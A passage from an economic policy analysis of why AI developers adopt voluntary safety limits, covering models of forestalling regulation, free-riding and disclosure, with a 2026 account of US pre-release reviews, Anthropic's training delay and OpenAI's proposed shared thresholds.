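Suppose lawmakers are considering a bill that would cost the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, $200 million. The bill has a 50% chance of passing, so its expected cost is $100 million. If a voluntary limit would reduce that chance to 20%, the expected cost would fall by $60 million, to $40 million. If the limit itself costs $40 million, the developer's expected net gain from adopting it is $20 million.

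In general, a company gains by adopting a limit when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > V

L is the cost of the law, and V is the cost of the limit. p₀ is the chance that the law passes if the company doesn't adopt the limit, and p₁ is the chance that it passes if the company does.

The developer gains more if the law would require the same work. If the whole $40 million spent on the limit counts towards compliance, the law would cost only another $160 million, and the developer ends up $28 million ahead by adopting the limit. A limit can also save money by making the law milder. If the bill's chances stay at 50% but lawmakers settle for a version that costs $140 million, the developer saves $30 million on average.

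If the bill has only a 10% chance of passing and the limit cuts this by the same proportion, to 4%, the limit is worth $12 million, which is too little for the developer to adopt it. A bill that is almost certain to pass also gives little reason to act, since cutting its chances from 95% to 90% is worth only $10 million. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that some scholars expect voluntary approaches to work best under a strong threat. By this calculation, adopting a limit makes sense only if the law is likely when companies do nothing and much less likely when they act.

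### Bargaining under a threat

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) presents the standard model, in which a regulator and a polluting firm negotiate over how much pollution the firm will cut. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a law. In a companion working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli showed that with a single firm there is always an agreement that benefits both sides.

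Suppose a law would require a full set of safeguards costing $200 million. Half the set would cost only $50 million because the developer would start with the easiest safeguards, and in general the cost rises with the square of the share completed. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, the developer expects to pay $100 million, so it would accept an agreement covering up to 71% of the safeguards. A regulator that cares only about safeguards expects to get half of them without an agreement, so it would accept anything above 50%. Both sides gain from any agreement between 50% and 71%.

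With a 20% chance of the law, the range falls to between 20% and 45% of the safeguards. Segerson and Miceli likewise found that a stronger threat of legislation generally leads to a stricter agreement. A strong enough threat can produce the ideal level of protection but doesn't guarantee it. A voluntary limit adopted when a law is unlikely may therefore be far too weak, even if it satisfies both sides.

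### Making a campaign not worth the trouble

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that try to discourage the public from campaigning for a law. The 1998 version quotes an official of an appliance manufacturers' association who thought the only way to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government".

The firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see this and decide whether to enter politics, which means spending time and money to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods.

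Suppose a law on AI would give the public protection worth $100 million, and campaigning for it would cost $30 million. The public would campaign and end up $70 million better off. But if companies first adopt limits worth $75 million to the public, a campaign could add only $25 million and would still cost $30 million. So the public doesn't campaign, and ends up $5 million better off than if it had. The companies avoid the stricter law and the expense of fighting it. Maxwell and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their model, where forestalling a law leaves both sides better off under certain conditions on how lobbying works.

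Companies can forestall a law with voluntary limits only when campaigning for the law is neither too expensive nor too cheap. If a campaign costs more than $100 million, nobody will start one and the companies need not offer anything. If it costs $5 million, the companies would have to offer limits worth more than $95 million to prevent it, and may prefer to fight. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warned that governments could do harm by subsidising consumer campaigns, because firms might give up on voluntary measures.

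They also assumed that firms cannot reverse their voluntary cuts, for example because the cuts are built into their production technology. But AI companies can rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic and xAI did in 2026. If Heron's developer drops its limit once the bill has failed, the public has to spend another $30 million to revive the campaign. Voters and lawmakers should therefore give less weight to a promise that is easy to withdraw.

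One remedy is to keep the threat in place. *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson and Wu, 2003) studies a policy in which farmers can cut pollution voluntarily but face a tax if they miss a goal set in advance. A legislature could similarly pass a law that imposes duties on AI developers only if they miss a stated target. Someone other than the developers would need to measure whether they had met it.

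### Evidence from toxic chemicals

US releases of seventeen toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although the government did not regulate them. Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation could explain the fall. They compared states by the share of people who belonged to conservation groups, on the theory that an organised public can more easily demand a law. Heavy pollution might itself lead people to join such groups, so they used a statistical method meant to separate the two effects. States with a larger share of members had lower releases even after this adjustment.

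These results show that firms responded to organised environmentalists, but fear of a law may not have been the reason. Conservation groups can also embarrass a company in front of its customers or neighbours. From 1987 the federal government required public disclosure of toxic releases, which would have made companies easier to embarrass. Maxwell and colleagues thought the disclosures had also increased the threat of regulation, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

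*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* used experiments to test whether voluntary limits reduce the demand for law. Voters, activists and government officials saw examples of voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

### When rivals share the benefit

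If Heron's developer prevents a law by adopting a limit, its rivals avoid the law too. Suppose the law would cost each of five companies $200 million. If Heron's developer alone adopts the limit, at a cost of $40 million, and the bill's chances fall from 50% to 20%, it has an expected gain of $20 million. Each of the other four has an expected gain of $60 million without paying for a limit, so every company would prefer that another one adopt it.

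The problem is worse if no single company can change the outcome on its own. Suppose each company that adopts the limit cuts the bill's chances by six percentage points. Adopting costs a company $40 million but is worth only $12 million to it, so nobody adopts. Yet if all five did, each would come out $20 million ahead. Segerson and Miceli also found that this temptation to free-ride makes an agreement less likely when there are several firms.

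Some companies may still adopt the limit. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faces a tax unless it meets a target for total emissions, and found that part of the industry has reason to join a voluntary agreement despite the free-riders. In the example, suppose the bill's chances fall from 50% to 20% only if at least three of the five companies adopt the limit. Once exactly three have adopted it, none of them will withdraw, because a company that withdrew would save $40 million but lose $60 million. The other two benefit from the bill's lower chances without paying for the limit.

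A joint commitment, such as the one sixteen companies signed in Seoul, can make a company more willing to adopt a limit early because it knows that others will share the cost. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms can forestall regulation in more situations when they coordinate, and thought antitrust law should allow them to agree on voluntary limits. Coordination could also let companies settle on the weakest limit that would satisfy lawmakers.

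### When a promise becomes the legal minimum

Lawmakers may copy a voluntary limit into law. Suppose the limit cuts the chance of the $200 million law to 20%, but creates a 40% chance of a milder law that makes the limit compulsory. For Heron's developer, the milder law would add $60 million in costs from audits and lost freedom to change its plans. The expected cost of $24 million turns the original gain of $20 million into a loss of $4 million. A company that expects lawmakers to copy its promises therefore has a reason to promise less.

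But the law would also apply to rivals that had not yet spent anything on the limit. If this brought Heron's developer $80 million in extra business, the milder law would leave it $20 million better off, and the expected gain from adopting the limit would rise to $28 million. Economists call this motive raising rivals' costs, and it is strongest for a company that can meet the requirement more cheaply than others.

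Some of the people who designed the first AI safety frameworks wanted lawmakers to copy the frameworks. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea before joining Anthropic, has described them as a testbed for regulation. He hoped that if political support for reducing AI risk was strong, the law would require at least what companies already did. If support was weak, voluntary practice might be the best available. He has since observed that policymakers care a lot about what companies can do without slowing down, so they find it easier to require what developers already do.

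The state laws on frameworks partly fulfil that hope, but in February 2026 Karnofsky thought no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. A company trying to forestall stricter rules might also welcome the state laws, because they mainly require it to follow rules it wrote itself.

### Promises in a race between companies

The pollution models leave out competition to be first. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two AI developers for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which require money and time, or skips them and moves faster. A developer that skips them risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. If both finish together, they split the prize.

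In their main example, the prize is 10,000, a safe developer needs about 100 rounds, and a developer that takes risks is 1.5 times as fast. Suppose that taking risks throughout brings a 50% chance of disaster. Leaving out the small income earned along the way, a developer's average winnings per round are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival takes risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer takes risks** | 75 | 37.5 |

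A developer earns more by taking risks, whatever its rival does, yet both would earn more if both were safe than if both took risks. With these speeds, this conflict exists when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers tend to choose safety anyway. Below 33%, two developers that both take risks earn more per round than two safe ones.

Han and colleagues first modelled punishing all risk-taking by slowing down anyone who skipped precautions. This could increase safety in the middle range. But when punishment was strong and easy to impose, it also suppressed risk-taking below 33%, where the model treats risk-taking as beneficial. They call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only in the middle range, but would need to know how dangerous the technology was before anyone had much experience with it.

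In the alternative, developers can promise before the race to be safe. The promise binds only if both make it, and then the rival or an outside institution can punish a developer that breaks it. A developer that openly refuses to promise faces no punishment. The version with punishment by rivals has five strategies:

- promise, keep the promise and punish a rival that breaks it;
- promise and keep it, but leave punishment to others;
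- promise and cheat;
- refuse to promise and take risks;
- refuse to promise but stay safe anyway.

Han and colleagues simulated 100 AI developers that tended to copy whichever strategies earned the most. When risk was low, developers that openly refused to promise safety prevailed, so there was no over-regulation. In much of the middle range of risk, developers did best if they kept their promises and punished those that broke theirs. These promise-keepers took risks against any rival that would not promise, so refusing gave the rival no advantage. When risk was high, developers stayed safe without needing a promise. Punishment by an institution gave similar results, although some promise-breakers survived when punishment was inefficient.

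The successful promise resembles a competitor clause, because the developer commits to acting safely only if its rival does too. The model therefore supports mutual promises more than a framework that one company adopts alone. SB 53, with its fines for broken frameworks, is fairly close to Han and colleagues' institutional version, except that a large developer can't openly refuse to have a framework, though it can write one that promises very little.

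The model's main weakness is its assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. A 20% chance of disaster can therefore be acceptable in the model, which would make no sense if the disaster might kill outsiders. Even the developers gain from such a risk only because their winnings are measured per round. Over the whole race, two developers that take a 20% risk can expect 4,000 each, rather than the 5,000 they would expect if both were safe, but they finish in two-thirds of the time. If outsiders could be harmed, the range in which unconditional rules over-regulate would shrink and might disappear.

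### A weak rule on the wrong company

A company may also try to influence whom a law covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer, which builds an AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use such as medicine. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to divide the revenue, the general developer builds the model and chooses how safe to make it, and the specialist can make it safer. Either company can withdraw, but then both earn nothing.

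In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose they split the revenue equally. If the general developer brings safety to g and the specialist raises it to f, they earn:

General developer: f/2 − g²

Specialist: f/2 − (f − g)²

Without regulation, each of the two companies adds safety until one more unit would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue from that unit. Each adds 0.25, so the product's safety level reaches 0.50.

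| Legal minimum | Safety from the general developer | Final safety | General developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the general developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If a minimum of 0.38 applies only to the specialist, the general developer can skip safety work entirely. The specialist still makes a small profit by bringing the product up to the minimum, so it stays in the market, but it has no reason to go further. The product ends up less safe than it would have been without the rule. Laufer and colleagues proved that some minimum below the unregulated level has this effect whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. In their own example, the companies renegotiate the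 split after the regulator sets a minimum of 0.49, and safety again falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

Suitable minimum safety requirements for both companies raise safety and make both richer. The companies would like to promise each other more safety work, but without a rule, the specialist could break its promise after the general developer had paid for its own share. A law makes the promises credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason some companies call for regulation.

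Both results depend on customers paying more for a safer product. If safety brought in no revenue, unregulated companies would not invest in it, and no minimum could make the product less safe. The model therefore suits failures that customers notice, such as bad medical advice, better than harm to strangers. It also assumes that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the rule strictly.

The table also shows why a general developer might favour weak rules on the businesses that use its models. When a minimum of 0.49 applies only to the specialist, the general developer earns about 30% more than it would without regulation, even though the product is slightly less safe.

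### Other reasons to adopt a limit

A company may adopt a limit because its leaders fear what its models could do. Karnofsky's first aim for frameworks was to make developers work urgently on safeguards, because they would be embarrassed to miss a standard they had published. Leaders who expect commercial pressure later may also want such a standard to restrain their own company.

A limit may also help a company recruit and keep researchers who worry about the technology. It may win business from customers who want assurance that a model is safe, especially if they can't judge this for themselves. Some limits also save money. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon mentions the theory that pollution is a sign of waste, so firms that cut it also cut their costs. Similarly, an AI developer that secures its model weights also protects its most valuable trade secret.

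These motives lead to different predictions.

| Main motive | If a bill fails | Position on a law | Where its limits are strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forestalling | Weakens its limits | Opposes it or seeks delay | Dangers that lawmakers are discussing |
| Sincere concern | Keeps them | Supports a law that would constrain itself too | The worst dangers, including those from internal use |
| Recruitment | Keeps them while staff care | Follows staff opinion | Dangers that researchers worry about |
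| Customer trust | Keeps them while customers value them | Has little interest | Failures that customers would notice |
| Raising rivals' costs | Presses for another bill | Supports a law set at its own current practice | Safeguards it can provide more cheaply than rivals |
| Shaping future law | Keeps them as a model for the next bill | Supports a law that copies its approach | Rules that lawmakers could easily copy |

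If companies adopt limits to forestall a law, we would also expect them to weaken some of their limits after it passes, because they can no longer prevent it. xAI's removal of its numerical limits fits this prediction, but fear of fines would explain it equally well.

A company that promised a pause to forestall a law would drop the promise once the law became unlikely, which could explain Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. Karnofsky, however, wrote that he already knew the prospects for regulation were poor and that he mainly wanted to fix flaws in the policy. A company could also care sincerely about a danger and still withdraw a promise that no longer seems likely to persuade others to follow.

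A wish to head off regulation doesn't by itself explain why OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had already committed to expensive new monitoring, so it had less to lose from a stricter law than a rival that had not. One way to tell whether OpenAI was sincerely concerned or trying to raise rivals' costs is to check whether it also supports duties it doesn't yet meet.

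A stronger test would use a bill that failed for reasons unrelated to the companies' promises, such as a change of government. If companies adopted limits mainly to forestall the law, the developers that the bill would have covered should weaken their limits over the following months, while others should not. There are so few developers that this comparison could only be suggestive. Internal documents would be better evidence, because they could show whether managers were discussing the bill when they chose the limit.

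## How did expected government action affect releases in 2026?

At the start of 2026, no federal rule in the United States governed when a developer could release an AI model, and the Trump administration opposed creating one. By July, although Congress had passed no law in the meantime, OpenAI was waiting for the administration's approval before making a model generally available.

### From Mythos to the executive order

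In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It released the model only to selected organisations, so that defenders could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. No federal programme required this, and the release influenced government action rather than resulting from it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, traces the executive order that followed in June to the Mythos announcement.

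On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced voluntary agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing, mainly for risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The administration renamed it in 2025, but its core work hardly changed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI was already working with government testers and cited their findings in its February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex.

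President Trump postponed signing an executive order planned for 21 May, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, links the delay to reported calls from technology executives and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. A commentary quoted in the forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* found that the only major change from the leaked draft was a cut in the government's pre-release review from 90 days to 30.

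President Trump's AI executive order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency consults those agencies and decides which models meet the threshold and count as "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

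Lawyers doubted that the review would feel voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that officials might use it to impose "soft mandates" and could widen or narrow its scope without telling the public. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

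### Two releases in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to direct Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its newly released public version, Claude Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer.

According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, but it did not. The officials appear to have feared that a jailbreak, a way around its safeguards, would give anyone access to the model's hacking abilities. Fable 5 was available again by August, when Anthropic loosened its biology filters.

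The legal basis was doubtful. A Harvard Law Review blog essay calls the export regulations a "strained fit" for this use. In 2025, the administration had rescinded a rule that would have created a control category for model weights. But even a legally weak order can be an effective threat, because a company loses customers from the first day and may wait months for a court to overturn it.

The government may also have had motives other than safety. Since February, the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court over whether to label the company a supply chain risk. Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials feared the model or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

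Two weeks later, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, twelve days after the preview.

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of government action changing a release in 2026, because OpenAI disclosed both its original plan and the reason for changing it. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI described the government's request as part of their ongoing engagement and might have agreed to a twelve-day delay anyway.

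Critics on the left and right concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the Center for American Progress both complained that a voluntary programme had become a requirement for approval. "Licensing" accurately describes what happened to GPT-5.6, except that an applicant for an ordinary licence can read the requirements and appeal against a refusal.

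### What a secret threshold does to placement

The White House finished the detailed framework for its programme by the deadline at the start of August but declined to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the contents, citing people briefed on it. A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

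A developer can aim just below a threshold only if it knows where the threshold is. Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, earns $750 million a year, so a 30-day delay costs about $62 million, and each extra hacking task it can solve is worth $10 million. A developer that knew the threshold would avoid landing within about 6 tasks above it, because those extra tasks would be worth less than the delay would cost.

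If the developer knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 80 tasks, each extra task in that range raises the chance of crossing it by one in thirty. The extra task adds about $2 million to the expected cost of delay but brings in $10 million, so the developer should build the best model it can. Keeping the threshold secret removes the reason to bunch below it, as long as crossing it leads only to a 30-day wait.

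The result reverses if crossing the threshold could lead to a long ban. If a ban would cost $600 million, each extra task adds $20 million in expected cost but brings in only $10 million. The developer would do best to stop at 50 tasks, the bottom of the range. The threat of another Fable-style order could therefore hold back models that are well below the real threshold, without producing a cluster of scores just under it.

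The developer can still choose when to ask the government to determine whether a model is covered, because the framework allows requests while the model is in development. If Heron's own safety tests take 45 days, its developer can submit the model when the tests begin without delaying the launch. Waiting until ten days before launch would delay it by twenty days and cost the developer about $41 million.

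Companies also have a reason to ask early because a model can improve before release. A version that solves 57 tasks in March might fall outside the programme, while the version on sale in May solves 66. Officials seem to have anticipated this, since in August they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Later submission makes the result more accurate but moves the review into the weeks when a delay is most disruptive.

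Axios reported that the framework would also limit employees' access to a model while the government examines it. For a company whose engineers use each new model to help build the next, this restriction might harm the company more than the lost sales, and submitting the model early would not avoid it.

A developer can also skip the review. Suppose this carries some risk of a two-month ban, which would cost Heron's developer about $125 million. If the review would delay the launch by the full 30 days, the developer should ask for it only if it thinks the risk of a ban is above about 50%. If the review can run alongside the developer's own tests, even a small risk justifies asking. This may be why a voluntary programme with no stated penalty can still attract companies.

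Companies that ask often also learn more about where the threshold is. If the government finds that a model solving 65 tasks is not covered, the developer can rule out half of the original thirty-task range. Answers to three well-chosen questions would narrow the range to about four tasks. The government could make this harder by moving the threshold, but a company with several models would still know more than a newcomer.

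Smaller companies have reason to resent that advantage. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while companies left out of the August meetings did not know what it contained. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) relays critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

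A developer could also avoid the review by publishing Heron's weights, because the framework excludes open models, though the developer would give up much of its income from selling access. The exclusion creates the wrong incentive for safety, since nobody can recall published weights if they turn out to be dangerous.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. Secrecy prevents developers from training models for the test tasks and attackers from using the benchmark to learn which skills worry the government most. But these reasons don't justify hiding the procedure, because the government could publish who decides, how long a review takes and how to appeal without revealing any test questions.

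### The programme after August

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met officials to discuss the framework. The White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public did not know which models the framework covers.

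| Release | Developer's own plan | Government action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Selected organisations only | None beforehand | Helped to prompt the June order |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Release, despite a request to pause | Export-control order | Withdrawn from all customers |
| GPT-5.6, June | Open launch | Request for a limited preview | Restricted for twelve days |
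| Anthropic's next frontier models, November | General release paused until filters improve | No publicly known request | No date announced |

Developers kept releasing models in the autumn, including OpenAI's Astra in September and Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 in November. Without a public list of covered models, outsiders can't tell whether the programme affected any of these releases. A developer that finished a review early and launched on schedule would look the same as one that never took part.

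The Hugging Face intrusion seems to have affected OpenAI more than the order did. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the intrusion had forced the company to pause training and that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development". A programme built around releases would not have covered the intrusion.

### Anthropic delays its next model

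In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He added that no safety incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay.

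Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, describes several other measures in the essay:

- Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
- It had limited internal use of one frontier model until it could test the model further.
- It was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards.
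- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on improving later ones.

The pause in releases did not affect models already on sale, and Anthropic had released its newest ones only three weeks earlier. The limit on internal use suggests that Anthropic had at least one stronger model. If it had nothing newer to sell, the pause would have had little effect at first.

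Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

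The two figures measure different things. Anthropic may fall up to six weeks behind in training one model, but its researchers continue their smaller experiments in the meantime and can use what they learn once the run begins. Amodei expects this work to recover some, "but far from all", of the lost time. If Anthropic needs the six weeks to secure its weights, the delay also lets it do that work before a more valuable model exists to steal, even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

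The 14-day wait could have a larger effect. The same forecasters estimate that if Anthropic kept to it while AI took over more of the research, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. These estimates aren't independent, and all depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

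### OpenAI proposes shared thresholds

OpenAI approached the same problem by proposing limits for all developers. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for these to be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, while a model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Developers would promise not to go beyond a limit until they understood their models' behaviour better and had better tools for monitoring it.

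OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Ordinary perplexity can't be below 1, so OpenAI must have used a different scale. Rivals would have to use the same scale before anyone could compare the companies' models.

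On the same day that Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. According to the summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified the threshold or what would count as passing.

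A shared limit addresses the free-rider problem that makes companies reluctant to slow down alone. But developers could stop just short of a public limit on perplexity much more easily than they could with the government's secret limit, because they can track a model's predictions throughout pretraining and end the run at any point. They could then make the model more capable with reinforcement learning or by letting it think for longer, neither of which perplexity captures well. Unless Pachocki's "other measurements" covered these gains, models would probably cluster just short of the limit while their abilities continued to grow.

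The level also determines which developers the limit restricts. A limit slightly beyond OpenAI's current models would barely affect OpenAI for a while but would stop a rival that was further ahead. OpenAI would show restraint much more convincingly by proposing a limit that its own next model would exceed. It has not proposed a number, so there is no way yet to tell which kind of limit it has in mind.

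### Safety, legislation or pressure?

Anthropic says it slowed down for safety. The expense of reassigning more than 100 engineers supports this account, as does Amodei's promise to extend the delay if security and alignment had not improved enough by January. Anthropic's policy did not require any of this, because in February the company had dropped its general promise to pause.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, accepted that the measures were real but thought 14 days hopelessly inadequate. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether there was a delay at all, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose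 a fake delay. That is some reassurance, but it would be better if an outside evaluator confirmed Anthropic's original schedule.

The evidence that Anthropic also wanted to shape legislation is stronger, because Amodei was open about it. He proposed five principles for a federal law, including mandatory testing and a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and presented the company's measures as first steps towards meeting them. The timing was also good. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that power in Washington was about to change hands and that calls for new restrictions were growing.

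This doesn't look like an attempt to forestall a law. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training. He also opposes using a federal law to override most stricter state rules or to weaken companies' liability for harm, in passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company hoping for a milder law would have little reason to ask for these things. Anthropic might still gain from a law that required things it already did, such as giving outside evaluators employee-like access. But the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is much longer than Anthropic's own 14 days and would constrain it as much as its rivals.

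Anthropic may also have had investors in mind, since it had gone public less than two weeks earlier. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI*, reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The rise suggests that shareholders didn't expect the delay to be very costly, though it doesn't show why Anthropic acted.

The case for government pressure is weakest for the training delay. Amodei gave no sign that officials had asked for it, and the June order concerns access before release, so delaying pretraining would be an indirect way to comply. Pressure is a more plausible motive for the pause in general releases. Officials had shut down Fable 5 because there was a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic was now holding back new models until its filters improved. Even without a new request, the company had reason to avoid a second ban. But it would also want better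 filters if its only concern was misuse.

The safety and legislative motives are compatible, since a company that wants everyone to slow down has to persuade lawmakers and may be more convincing if it slows down first. Anthropic's decision in January will be a partial test of which motive better explains the delay. If the company extends the delay because its security work is unfinished, even though Congress is making no progress on a bill, safety will be the better explanation. If it begins training on schedule, outsiders will need to know what security standard it had set in advance and whether it met it.

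## What changes when only the developer knows what the model can do?

Outsiders will judge Anthropic's January decision largely by what Anthropic tells them about its security. Most releases pose the same problem, because only the developer knows how its model did on every test, how hard the testers tried and what the published report leaves out. Economists call this private information. Their theories about what the better-informed side will reveal differ mainly in their assumptions about what that side knows and what others can check.

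### Why silence should give a company away

The simplest theory predicts that people with private information will disclose it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them, and they can check any claim after the sale. If the seller promises at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Every seller therefore states the true number.

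Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for what he called persuasion games, such as a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. If the regulator can tell when the firm is withholding information, it should assume the worst, so the firm does best to disclose everything.

Suppose AI models have risk scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and every developer wants to look safe. If people assume a silent developer has the average score of 50, every developer below 50 will publish. The silent ones then average 75, so those below 75 publish too, and this continues until only the developer with the highest score has no reason to publish. A government would then need to ban lying about scores, but wouldn't need to require disclosure.

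AI companies withhold some information, often for good reason. In its comparison of the frameworks in force in 2025, the Future of Life Institute notes that Meta withheld details of how someone could carry out each of its threat scenarios. Anthropic shared its list of worrying weapons capabilities only with selected organisations. Such details could help an attacker, so readers can't treat every redaction as bad news. But a company can also give this reason for withholding an embarrassing result.

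The theory also requires an audience that penalizes a seller for withholding information. Grossman's buyers do this by paying less for a box they suspect is empty. A business that buys access to an AI model mostly wants it to be useful, and would bear little of the harm if someone else used the model to make a weapon, so it has little reason to pay less because the developer did not report a biology result.

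### When the company might have no result

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two explanations for why managers withhold information even when disclosing it would not hurt the business itself. In the better-known one, outsiders can't tell whether a manager has any information, so a manager who stays silent may have nothing to disclose.

If 100 AI models have risk scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 25 of their developers have no usable result, those 25 models have an average risk of 50. Of the 75 developers with a result, the 50 whose models score below about 67 publish. The other 25, whose models average 83, stay silent. The whole silent group then averages 67, the score at which publishing stops being worthwhile. The most dangerous third of the tested models therefore stays hidden. If only one developer in sixteen lacked a result, the cut-off would rise to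 80, and a fifth of the tested models would stay hidden.

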